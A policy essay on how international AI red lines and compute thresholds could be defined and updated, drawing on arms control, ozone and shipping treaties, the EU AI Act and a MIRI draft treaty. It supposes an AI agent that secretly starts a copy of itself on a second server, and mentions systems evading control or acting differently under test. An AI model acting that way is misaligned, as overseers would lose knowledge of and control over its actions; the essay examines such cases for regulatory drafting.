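A threshold goes out of date quickly only if the thing it measures changes quickly. The 1% limit on toxic chemicals in mixtures took twelve years to agree, but nothing in the chemical industry doubles every few months and changes what that limit means. For AI, a limit on how long a system may take to shut down would probably last much longer than a limit on how capable it may be.

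### Banning by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rule, known as the general purpose criterion, to toxic chemicals. Because the criterion defines prohibited items by their intended use, the bans cover new items without anyone having to list them.

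The criterion works well for inventions that the drafters could not foresee. The 1972 biological convention predates practical genetic engineering, but a state that engineers a new virus for use as a weapon still breaches it. Its members have never amended the text. Novichoks, too, were illegal as weapons long before they were added to a schedule.

Purposes are hard to prove, so both treaties also require the types and quantities held to be consistent with a permitted purpose. Protection against chemical weapons is a permitted purpose, and a military laboratory could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks. If it held 40 tonnes, the quantity alone would be enough to reject that explanation, without any evidence of what its director intended.

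The main objection to purpose definitions is that they only postpone the argument. Drafters finish sooner because they don't have to agree on every item, but members then have to decide each disputed case, perhaps by consensus and with an accused state present. The 19-year dispute over aerosolised anaesthetics shows how slow that can be. It didn't depend on anyone inventing a new chemical, but on how to read the permitted purpose of "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control.

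A durable definition does not ensure that states obey it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after it joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The programme was plainly illegal under the text, but the treaty had no inspectors who could have found it.

Defenders of purpose definitions reply that lists can supplement them. In the chemical convention, an outdated schedule weakens inspection but leaves no gap in the ban. The drafters also combined several kinds of definition in one clause, which defines a chemical weapons production facility. It covers equipment for making any Schedule 1 chemical. It also covers equipment for making any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country or anywhere else under its control. The second part applies even to chemicals that nobody had invented in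 1992, and inspectors can check the one-tonne limit.

This reply is convincing for chemicals but less so for AI, because a general-purpose AI model has no obvious equivalent of types and quantities. The same model can help a student with chemistry homework or a terrorist with a nerve agent, and the second use doesn't require a larger quantity of anything inspectors could measure in the model. Inspectors might instead look at what the developer trained the model on, who has access to it and which requests it refuses, but these are weaker evidence than a 40-tonne stockpile of a chemical.

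Purpose definitions also miss harm that nobody intends. If an AI system evades its operators' control, everyone involved may have had a good purpose. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on the future of AI, argues that bans on AI behaviour matter most for such harms. It proposes three tests for a good red line: people can define and measure the behaviour, a violation is obviously unacceptable, and the line applies everywhere and at all times.

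### Self-replication, written four ways

Self-replication is a common candidate for a red line. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that no AI should "be able to" copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. The World Economic Forum article says more briefly that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves".

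The IDAIS wording, "be able to", covers an ability, so a system could breach it without ever copying itself. But to show that a system has this ability, somebody must test it and choose a pass mark, which turns the ban back into a numerical threshold. The Forum's wording, "create", covers an act and needs no pass mark, but regulators might not see a breach until a copy already exists.

A fairly ordinary case shows how the four kinds of definition differ. An employee of a small firm tells an AI agent on Friday, "Keep the website monitor running over the weekend, whatever happens." The agent has passwords for two of the firm's servers. It copies its program, settings and notes from the first server to the second and starts them there, in case the first server crashes. On Monday the firm has two agents, but the employee knows about only one. Both use the same underlying model, which runs on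 the developer's computers, so the agent has not copied the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

| Kind | Possible wording | Did the agent or anyone else breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nobody may release a system that completes more than half of a standard set of self-copying tasks without help | Not if the system scored 40% before release |
| List | No AI system may copy its own weights, rent a server or open an account in order to run there | No, the agent did none of these |
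| Purpose | Nobody may build or use an AI system to spread copies beyond human control | No, the employee wanted a reliable monitor |
| Behaviour | No AI system may start a copy of itself unless a person has approved that copy | Yes, nobody approved the copy |

Only the behaviour version covers the case, and it would still need interpretation. The firm could argue that, with "whatever happens", the employee approved anything the agent found necessary. The IDAIS wording leaves less room for this argument because it requires "explicit" approval and also assistance, which the employee did not give.

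It is less clear that a red line should cover this agent. It did no harm, and most people would probably call the second copy a nuisance. If agents did this thousands of times a day, a ban that covered every case would fail the Forum's test of obvious unacceptability, and governments might stop taking reports of breaches seriously. Drafters could require an aggravating fact, such as the agent hiding the copy or keeping it running after someone told it to stop. That would make the ban more sensible but breaches harder to establish, because the aggravating fact could be disputed too.

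If a criminal tells an agent to spread itself to as many computers as it can and approves every copy, that approval means the behaviour definition no longer applies. The purpose definition now does, because the criminal wanted the copies to spread beyond anyone's control. The two definitions miss different cases, so a treaty would probably need both.

Each version would also go out of date in its own way. The threshold's standard tasks would probably become too easy for models, given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within six months of its release. Someone would find a method of copying that was not on the list, as the agent in the example did without trying. The wording of the purpose version would last longest, but members would have to agree on what human control means. The behaviour version depends on the word "copy", which is already hard to apply to AI. A company that serves a million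 users runs many copies of the same model at once, and its software starts more when traffic rises. Drafters would have to say whether those count, and revisit the answer when companies change how they run their models.

The IDAIS statement extends its ban on unapproved self-copying to new systems of similar or greater abilities. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the ban by training a nearly identical system instead of copying itself. But AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and a researcher who clicks to approve each stage might satisfy the wording without understanding what the system has built.

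### Shutdown, weapons and impersonation

One possible red line published alongside the Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them. Inspectors could test this behaviour by ordering a system to stop and timing its response, at least if the system doesn't behave differently during tests.

The word "system" is hard to interpret because it could mean one installation or every copy of a model. The owner of a single installation can normally cut the power. But if the word covers every copy, any model that people can freely download already meets the definition, because its developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. A government that promotes open models would probably insist on the narrower reading, and one that fears them might prefer the broader one.

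IDAIS would ban systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. The increase depends on what people could do without the system. As search tools and other AI models improve, a new model adds less to what an attacker can already do, so a more capable model could pass a test that an older one failed. The increase also depends on the user, since a paragraph that is useless to a novice might save an experienced chemist a year. The World Economic Forum article acknowledges that this line is hard to define because the effectiveness of advice depends on what the user intends and already knows.

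Drafters could borrow some definitions from existing treaties. The Global Call's example refers to systems that violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which would bring in the general purpose criterion and the understandings states have developed about it. The AI treaty would not need its own definition of a chemical weapon, but would still have to define "help".

Impersonation is probably the easiest of these lines to write. The Forum's version requires AI systems to disclose that they are not human. Anyone can test this by asking, and the result doesn't depend on how capable the system is. Some cases are harder, such as when an assistant drafts an email and its owner sends it unread. These cases will become more common as more people use AI, but a regulator could settle many with a short rule about who must disclose what.

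### The criticism that the Global Call has no lines

Soon after the Global Call's launch, critics objected that its examples set no clear threshold. On their view, a red line is an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed. The examples describe bad things that AI might do, some of which may already have happened, depending on how one reads the examples. Models keep improving on tests related to self-replication, with no natural place to draw a line. The critics also noted that one could write a ban on AI that threatens jobs, or uses too much water, in exactly the same form. They feared that signatories understood the Call very differently and would quarrel over it later.

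One of the organisers replied that the wording had to come from negotiation, and that putting a specific line in the Call would probably have ended the project. The organisers were unsure about the wording and thought some versions would do more harm than good. They have since conceded that a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would probably have been a mistake, although caution was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

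They also argued that a threshold doesn't have to fall at a natural boundary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants choose a maximum probability of catastrophe, and choosing one matters more than where they set it. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can draw a line on a continuous scale. Such a threshold also lasts, because people's tolerance for disasters changes more slowly than AI does. However, engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails from long records of use, and nobody has comparable records for a new AI system.

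The critics seem right about the examples as written, particularly help with weapons, where what counts as a violation depends on the user. They are less persuasive about impersonation, because a regulator could write a workable test for it fairly quickly. Their worry about signatories is also hard to dismiss, because delegations at the talks on autonomous weapons accepted the same words but disagreed about which weapons they covered.

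Asked for something more exact, the organiser pointed to OpenAI's criteria for critical levels of risk, one of which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI would treat the level as critical if AI brought about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. This threshold is more precise than any of the Call's examples, and the comparison with 2024 stays fixed as models improve. But it takes several months to confirm that the threshold has been met. If "several" means three, the developer would by then have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace.

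## Giving a technical body the power to change definitions

Numerical limits on AI go out of date faster than other definitions, but they are also the simplest to update, because only a number has to change. Drafters could let technical experts, rather than diplomats, make that change.

How much time a technical body saves depends on its powers. An advisory body can only give governments its opinion. A body with the right to propose can submit a new text that governments must answer. A body with the right to decide can change the definition on its own, though governments usually keep some way to overrule it.

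### Advice that waited for governments

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board can only advise, so it could not force a decision during the almost nine years that member states took to act on its advice about chemical mixtures.

Governments were wary of the board from the start. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, during the treaty negotiations. Other delegations came to accept the idea but disagreed over how to divide responsibilities between the Director-General and the member states, so the drafters kept the wording vague. The diplomats who prepared the OPCW's work then failed for more than four years to agree on the board's terms of reference. After the treaty took effect, the member states set a deadline and agreed on them in about seven months. Their first budget for the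 board paid for one meeting a year, and any extra meetings had to be held at no cost to the OPCW.

Although the board had no power to decide anything, it did not meet until September 1998, more than 16 months after the treaty took effect. An AI time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 16-fold in that time. States that want a technical body for AI would benefit from agreeing on its powers and budget before their treaty enters into force.

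### A threshold that experts can change for thirty days

MIRI's draft AI treaty would let an expert change a limit immediately, at least for a month. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text with a commentary. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the working limits count the operations that developers use in training:

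- The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Runs below 10^22 need no approval.
- For models that existed before the treaty, the ban on further training starts at 10^23.

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, so the ban would have covered some models that existed in 2025.

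A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, proposes changes to these numbers. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, oversees the body, and either country can veto its decisions. But where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change training limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless every council member consents to it.

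Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations and finds it as capable as models that needed 10^24 when the treaty began. An American company is about to start a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations.

| Day | What happens | Ban applies above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General lowers the limit with immediate effect | 3 × 10^23 |
| 10 | The company had planned to start its run today but may not | 3 × 10^23 |
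| 20 | China approves the change, and the United States asks for more evidence | 3 × 10^23 |
| 30 | The United States vetoes the change, which lapses | 10^24 |
| 31 | The company asks for permission to start its run | 10^24 |
| 37 | If the run started on day 31 on 1,000 H100 chips, it ends about now | 10^24 |

If both governments had approved, the settlement time would have been thirty days from the test result. With a four-month doubling time, the drift factor would have been about 1.2, far lower than any in the arms control record. The new limit would also have applied throughout those thirty days, so even that drift would have done little harm.

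After the veto, the company still can't start the run on its own. Runs in the monitored range need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so China could refuse this run and every similar one. The veto therefore does less harm than it first appears to, at least for the 10^24 limit. If the Director-General had lowered the 10^22 limit instead, a veto would have removed all oversight from runs just below 10^22, and no inspector could have stopped them.

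The draft does not say whether a government may use its veto before day 30. The general veto has no exception for emergency changes, so the United States could argue that it can cancel the change on day 3, and the company would then start on schedule. The draft also does not say whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31. The council can dismiss the Director-General, but apparently only by consensus, so one friendly government might be able to keep the Director-General in office and the limit in force month after month. Negotiators should settle both questions, which would take a sentence each, because the answers determine whether an emergency change lasts three days or indefinitely.

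Thirty days can also be too short for a change to have any effect. For example, with the ban at 3 × 10^23 operations, sixteen unmonitored chips could reach it in about seven months instead of two years. To restore some of the margin, the Director-General might halve the permitted size of unmonitored clusters to eight chips, which would double the time to more than 14 months. Owners of newly covered clusters would then have to move them to monitored facilities. When the treaty first takes effect, states get 120 days to find and move such clusters, and they must normally announce each transfer 14 days ahead. If owners again needed close to 120 days, the emergency change would lapse before most of them had complied.

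### A council that votes

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the same draft, titled *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This version also lets a Director-General change thresholds for thirty days, but a majority of the council can then make the change permanent. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and votes if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. The rules for amending the treaty itself, in *Article XIV*, also differ between the two versions.

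| | Version with a veto | Version with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China, with room for others | 15 states, ten of them elected for two years |
| Keeping an emergency change after day 30 | Every council member must agree | A majority of those present and voting must agree |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time |
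| Amending the treaty's main text | The council members agree among themselves | All parties must accept, or none may reject a council recommendation within 90 days |

In the example, the United States would have one vote out of 15 instead of a veto. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so as few as six could keep the lower limit in force against American and Chinese objections. That makes a quick decision much more likely but gives both governments a strong reason not to join.

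The version with a vote is less strict in one way. If the emergency change failed, the company could start its run if the agency didn't respond within a month, whereas the version with a veto requires two signatures. The veto version makes the numbers hard to change but blocks individual runs by default. It also makes the treaty easier to amend, because the United States and China could rewrite it for everyone else. Scher and colleagues correctly argue that requiring fewer signatures makes an agreement more flexible, but the other members might not see that as an advantage.

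### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU already has a legal AI threshold that officials can change without a new law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A badly chosen number does less harm in a presumption than in a ban, because the developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model that falls below the threshold.

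The Commission must also change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under a power given to it by the law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. No single government can block the change, because the governments need a qualified majority to object.

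The rules on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The article adds that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

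As of April 2026, the Commission had not completed a revision whose duration could be measured. The threshold was more than two years old, and the Commission had held the power to change it for most of that period. This is evidence against blaming the veto for slow changes to definitions. As in the Novichok case, the delay came before anyone filed a proposal, and a quick procedure for handling proposals cannot shorten that delay.

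The Commission may have had reasons to hesitate. Bertuzzi points to a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. One reason to raise it is that companies now train with more computing power, so a threshold meant to pick out a few exceptional models now covers many ordinary ones. But if training efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would need only about a ninth of that two years later, which is a reason to lower it.

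Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models of the day should rise, as the American export limit on computers repeatedly did, while one meant to identify models above a fixed level of danger should fall. The Act refers both to the state of the art and to better algorithms, so its wording supports either purpose. Choosing between them is a political decision, and delegating the threshold to experts works poorly if lawmakers have not made that decision first.

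### Whether the science can keep pace

Experts with the power to change a threshold still need evidence that it is out of date. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit in 2023, reviews research on AI's capabilities and risks. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and shorter updates followed that October and November because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts are to publish a summary report once a year and are not allowed to prescribe policy in it.

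If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the year between reports. Interim updates help, but both groups are advisory, and neither has a treaty threshold to maintain. Both also rely largely on published research, which comes out months after the work it describes.

Access probably matters more than the publishing schedule, as METR found when it could include Anthropic's unreleased models. The technical body in the MIRI draft would have such access. Before a monitored run started, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give the body's staff supervised access to the data and estimate the number of operations. The staff could ask for copies of the model during training, test them and order a pause. They would therefore see a more efficient training method when a developer first used it in a declared run, perhaps months before a scientific panel could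 read about it.

They would still miss secret runs and runs below 10^22 operations. They might also misjudge old models, because users sometimes find new prompting methods that make an existing model perform much better. The draft therefore has the technical body follow such discoveries as well.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, made a more modest proposal in *AI risk thresholds*, a paper for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The paper suggests that experts agree on interim thresholds without waiting for the science to mature, and revise them regularly. The thresholds would cover abilities such as helping to make biological agents, self-replication and rewriting one's own code, and would include an upper limit on training compute. The paper points out that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus where data are scarce. However, those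 regulators usually deal with hazards that stay the same while they study them. A radiation dose does the same damage ten years later, so experts can keep improving their estimate of it, whereas estimates of AI risk have to improve faster than the models change.

### Will states delegate, and to whom?

Many governments would refuse to let officials they don't control decide matters of national security. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, and that some states may suspect the agency of serving its strongest members. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

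Supporters can reply that states need not delegate everything. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a different procedure for each definition, depending on how much is at stake and how quickly technology could overtake it. Experts might decide alone how to count operations on different kinds of chip, while governments keep control of the level at which the ban starts. This is sensible, but technical and political questions are hard to separate. When the Wassenaar states changed how they measured computer speed, the weight they gave to each type of processor decided which machines companies could sell freely. For the same reason, governments that care about the ban will soon take an interest in how operations are counted.

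The thirty-day limit answers this objection better, since a government that disagrees loses only a month. That would probably satisfy states that already want the treaty to work. But states that distrust it would consider a month's interruption of their leading company's training a serious loss, especially if a rival's official had ordered it.

Experts often disagree, and on AI they disagree about basic matters such as whether progress is speeding up. This makes it harder to apply France's argument for the OPCW's board, which was partly that science is universal and can give an objective assessment. Experts may also depend on the people they regulate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the most advanced models. A technical body would have to recruit from that group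 or from people who know it well, and many recruits would have friends, shares or future jobs in the industry.

Governments can also capture an expert body. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first Director-General, José Bustani, after the United States campaigned for his removal, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General would serve for four years and could be reappointed once by governments whose companies the limits would hurt. A single longer term would reduce the pressure to please those governments. Requiring published reasons for each change would also help, although some of the evidence would be secret.

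Disagreement among experts matters less for an emergency power than for a permanent one. A Director-General who acts on uncertain evidence can use the thirty days to collect more, and an unnecessary limit delays some training by a month. Waiting for certainty could be an irreversible mistake if the danger is real. This argument works only if false alarms are rare, because governments would stop approving changes after a few of them.

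### What the veto costs

The veto could bring back the delays that delegation was supposed to remove. *Lit review of some international organisations* quotes the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014), who say that requiring more states to agree makes decisions harder but leaves fewer states that the others can outvote and exploit. The United States and China would probably insist on the extreme case, a veto for every council member.

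Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the thresholds, and it does make a compute limit harder to raise. But a fixed limit allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient, so a government that blocks a lower limit gets a slightly looser ban every month without having to persuade anyone.

The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into more efficient training. If that ban works, deadlock does less damage. If it works only partly, drafters could write the treaty so that the limit falls automatically each year by an amount they agree on in advance. States would then need consensus to stop the reduction instead of to start it. This would deal with steady progress but not with sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven,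 equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The emergency power is more useful for such jumps.

Drafters could also let an emergency limit stay in force after day 30 unless the council votes to remove it, so that a government that objects has to win over the others. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) series on AI chips that can enforce agreed rules themselves proposes limited lifetimes for updates, with longer ones in cases of disagreement and a basic set of rules as the fallback. This would also suit a treaty, because a deadlock would extend the most recent limit for a while instead of immediately restoring an old one. A treaty could also require separate majorities in several blocs of states, which would protect each bloc without giving every member a veto. If the council had only two members, however, each would be its own bloc and would therefore have a veto.

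### Thresholds that rest on weak measurements

Even a trusted body with full powers might not know where to set a threshold. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their computing thresholds guesses and admit nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They set the thresholds low to leave room for error.

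That is a reasonable way to set the first limit, but it is harder to use for later changes. To lower the limit, the Director-General needs evidence that a model below it is too dangerous, and the council can always answer that the tests are unreliable. METR's estimates for the longest tasks have margins of error wide enough for two governments to draw opposite conclusions from the same result. A government that wants to veto a change will therefore nearly always have a scientific reason, as Russia did when it objected to the Novichok proposal.

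Negotiators could reduce this problem by deciding what evidence would justify a lower limit before they know whom that limit would hurt. The treaty could name a set of tests, the software that runs them and a pass mark, and require the Director-General to lower the limit when a model below it passes. The tests would go out of date, as ARC-AGI-3 did within about six months, so the technical body would have to replace them regularly. But governments might find it easier to let experts choose next year's tests than to let them decide, during a dispute, whether an American or a Chinese company may finish training its model.

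## Decisions between sessions, tacit acceptance and provisional application

Governments that refuse to let experts set definitions can still shorten their own procedures. A treaty change usually cannot take effect until a meeting adopts it, enough governments consent and, sometimes, parliaments ratify it. Treaty law offers a way to reduce each delay. An intersessional decision is one that members take between regular meetings of the full membership. Under tacit acceptance, a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Provisional application means applying a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force.

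### Meetings that cannot decide

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have met nearly every year since 2003, but for most of that time their annual meetings had almost no power to make decisions. The members settled for yearly discussions of set topics after talks on adding inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001. The meetings were to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action", and only the review conference, held every five years, could act on their conclusions. In November 2003, for example, the members discussed how laboratories should secure dangerous germs, but the next review conference did not meet until the end of 2006.

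An AI time horizon would grow about 500-fold over three years if it doubled every four months, and 35-fold if it doubled every seven months. At the 2011 review conference, several governments proposed letting the annual meetings make some decisions, but the members did not agree.

The same convention still had no scientific advisory body in 2021, when, according to The Trench, there was no political consensus that it needed one. The pandemic delayed the next review conference until late 2022. Members agreed there to develop a way of reviewing science, but left the details to a working group that also had to decide by consensus.

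The OPCW can act much faster because its Executive Council may take binding decisions between conferences. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, and 13 days later the council adopted a plan for destroying the country's chemical weapons. The annual conference was not due until December. The plan, set out in the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), required inspections to begin by 1 October and the council to meet within 24 hours if the Director-General reported a delay.

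Some bodies can change their rules without meeting. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, member governments can change the lists of protected species by post. Once the secretariat has circulated its advice on a proposal, members have 60 days to comment, then 30 days from receiving the comments to object. If nobody objects, the change takes effect 90 days later, so the process takes about six months. If somebody objects, the members vote by post, and the change needs two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least half the members voting within 60 days. Members rarely use this procedure and make most changes at their conferences, which they hold about every three years.

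The UN General Assembly moved faster still when the pandemic stopped it from meeting in person. On 27 March 2020 it adopted a silence procedure, which let it pass a draft without waiting for a meeting if no state objected within 72 hours. Six days later it adopted its first resolution this way, on global solidarity against the virus. The procedure still required consensus, and a Russian draft with a passage against sanctions failed that same week because several delegations objected.

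An AI treaty would probably need both kinds of written procedure. Suppose a company and an inspector disagree over whether restarting an agent after a crash counts as making a copy. If every government found the answer obvious, they could settle it by email in three days. If one government objected, the silence procedure would send the question to the next meeting, while a procedure like the one in CITES would end in a vote.

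### Silence as consent

Even after a meeting has adopted a change, governments can take years to accept it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had this problem with SOLAS, its main safety treaty. IMO's *Conventions* explains that amendments to its early treaties took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted them. Because the treaties kept gaining members, amending one normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, so in 1974 they adopted a new convention that included them all.

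Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted two years after IMO sends it to governments, unless more than a third of them object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. IMO's safety committee can shorten the period to one year. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

Governments never extended this procedure to the convention that created IMO, so that convention's amendments offer a useful comparison. Two-thirds of the members must accept an amendment, which then takes effect 12 months later. According to United Nations treaty records, an amendment adopted in November 1991 took effect in December 2008, 17 years later. It only gave a committee on port paperwork a permanent legal basis, so strong opposition is unlikely to explain the delay. The United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention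 on the International Maritime Organization* shows that another amendment, adopted in November 1993, took nine years. i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* lists a set adopted in December 2021 as still not in force.

Russia's objection alone delayed the Novichok listing under the Chemical Weapons Convention by about eight months. The listing would have passed on schedule under IMO's rule, because at least 65 of the convention's 193 members, or a group that was large by some other measure, would have had to object to stop it.

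Under IMO's SOLAS convention, an amendment does not bind a government that objected to it, even after it has taken effect for everyone else. A similar rule would have let Russia stay outside the Novichok listing. Such opt-outs are a bigger problem for weapons than for ships. If one country keeps an older lifeboat standard, the others are still safer with the new one, but a ban on a weapon or an AI capability loses much of its value if the country most likely to develop it can opt out.

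Tacit acceptance is also slow compared with AI progress. In the 18 to 24 months it takes, a time horizon would grow 23-fold to 64-fold at the faster rate and 6-fold to 11-fold at the slower one. But shipowners may need some of that time to refit their vessels, while an AI developer doesn't have to rebuild anything to obey a lower limit on training, so an AI treaty could reasonably allow 30 or 60 days for objections.

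### A change that nobody could adopt

Tacit acceptance starts only after members adopt a change, and in the past two years IMO's members have failed to adopt an important one, the Net-Zero Framework. It would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. When members met to adopt it in October 2025, the United States asked them to switch to explicit acceptance, which would require two-thirds of governments to confirm the change in writing.

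Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the US delegation accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Brazil's delegate answered that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". The chair found that most members wanted to keep the existing rule, but members then voted to postpone adopting the framework for a year. The US government had also threatened to retaliate against countries that backed the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026).

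In May 2026 the members set up a working group that would meet twice before the end of November, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). The group finished without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations had by then raised a new objection that a scheme with mandatory payments falls outside the part of the pollution treaty it was supposed to amend. On 4 December the members deferred the decision a second time and agreed to keep talking in 2027, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

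Almost 14 months after the first attempt, the 18 to 24 months that IMO normally needs had not started. Most governments supported the framework's basic design, and they could use both intersessional meetings and tacit acceptance. The American request suggests that governments accept silence as consent when changes are minor, but contest the procedure itself when a change could cost them a lot. An AI red line would almost certainly be one of the expensive changes.

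### The ozone treaty's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol goes further than IMO's treaties because its parties can adopt changes, called adjustments, that bind governments that voted against them. A government must submit its proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If consensus fails, adoption requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps its official records, has notified them.

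At a meeting in London on 29 June 1990, the parties adopted both an adjustment and an ordinary amendment. The adjustment, which tightened the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, took effect in a little over eight months. The amendment, which added new chemicals and needed ratification, took more than 25 months.

Adjustments cannot add a chemical to the treaty. Governments first proposed limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, in 2009. The parties agreed on an amendment in October 2016 that took effect in January 2019. At the pace of the 1990 adjustment, an AI treaty with the same rule would take at least 14 months to lower a training limit after the change was proposed. Its members would need a full amendment to add a red line on self-replication or to replace training compute with a better measure.

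The parties have reportedly reached consensus on every adjustment so far, so no major government has had to obey one that it voted against. The power to vote may still have helped produce that consensus, since a lone opponent that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain.

### Why arms control treaties rarely go so far

A country outvoted on a refrigerant under the Montreal Protocol has to pay for substitutes, and the protocol has a fund to help developing countries do so. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. Arms control treaties seldom have anything comparable to offer or withhold, and a country that loses a vote on a weapon may end up weaker than a rival, which no fund can make up for.

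Outvoting a powerful state may also drive it out of the treaty. Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. If two-thirds of an AI treaty's members imposed a lower training limit on the United States or China, they might lose one of the two countries to which the limit mattered most.

Legislatures are another obstacle, because they ratify a particular text and may not want diplomats to change it later. The US Congress, for example, insisted on its own say over the missile defence texts of 1997. In 2006 a US appeals court also refused to treat a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, as enforceable American law. The decision wasn't an adjustment, but the judges thought that letting an international meeting make domestic law would raise serious constitutional problems.

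Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted part of this risk, because a two-thirds vote of their conference can change the schedules for all of them, but not the definition of a chemical weapon.

IMO's tonnage rule might offer a compromise. An AI treaty could let a change pass unless the objectors include a third of the members or host half of the world's AI computing capacity. A single small state could then no longer block a change. The leading AI states would keep some protection, though how much would depend on who owns the computers. If one country had more than half of the capacity, it could veto every change alone.

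### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Ratification often takes years, and a treaty normally binds nobody in the meantime. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop doing so by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

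That article leaves much open, so the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spent years studying how states use it and produced the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021). The guide does not bind states, but the UN General Assembly (2021) brought it to their attention that December. According to the commission, provisional application creates a legal obligation, and a state that breaches it is responsible as it would be for any other breach of international law. States can also provisionally apply only the clauses that set up a monitoring body, so that the body can start work early.

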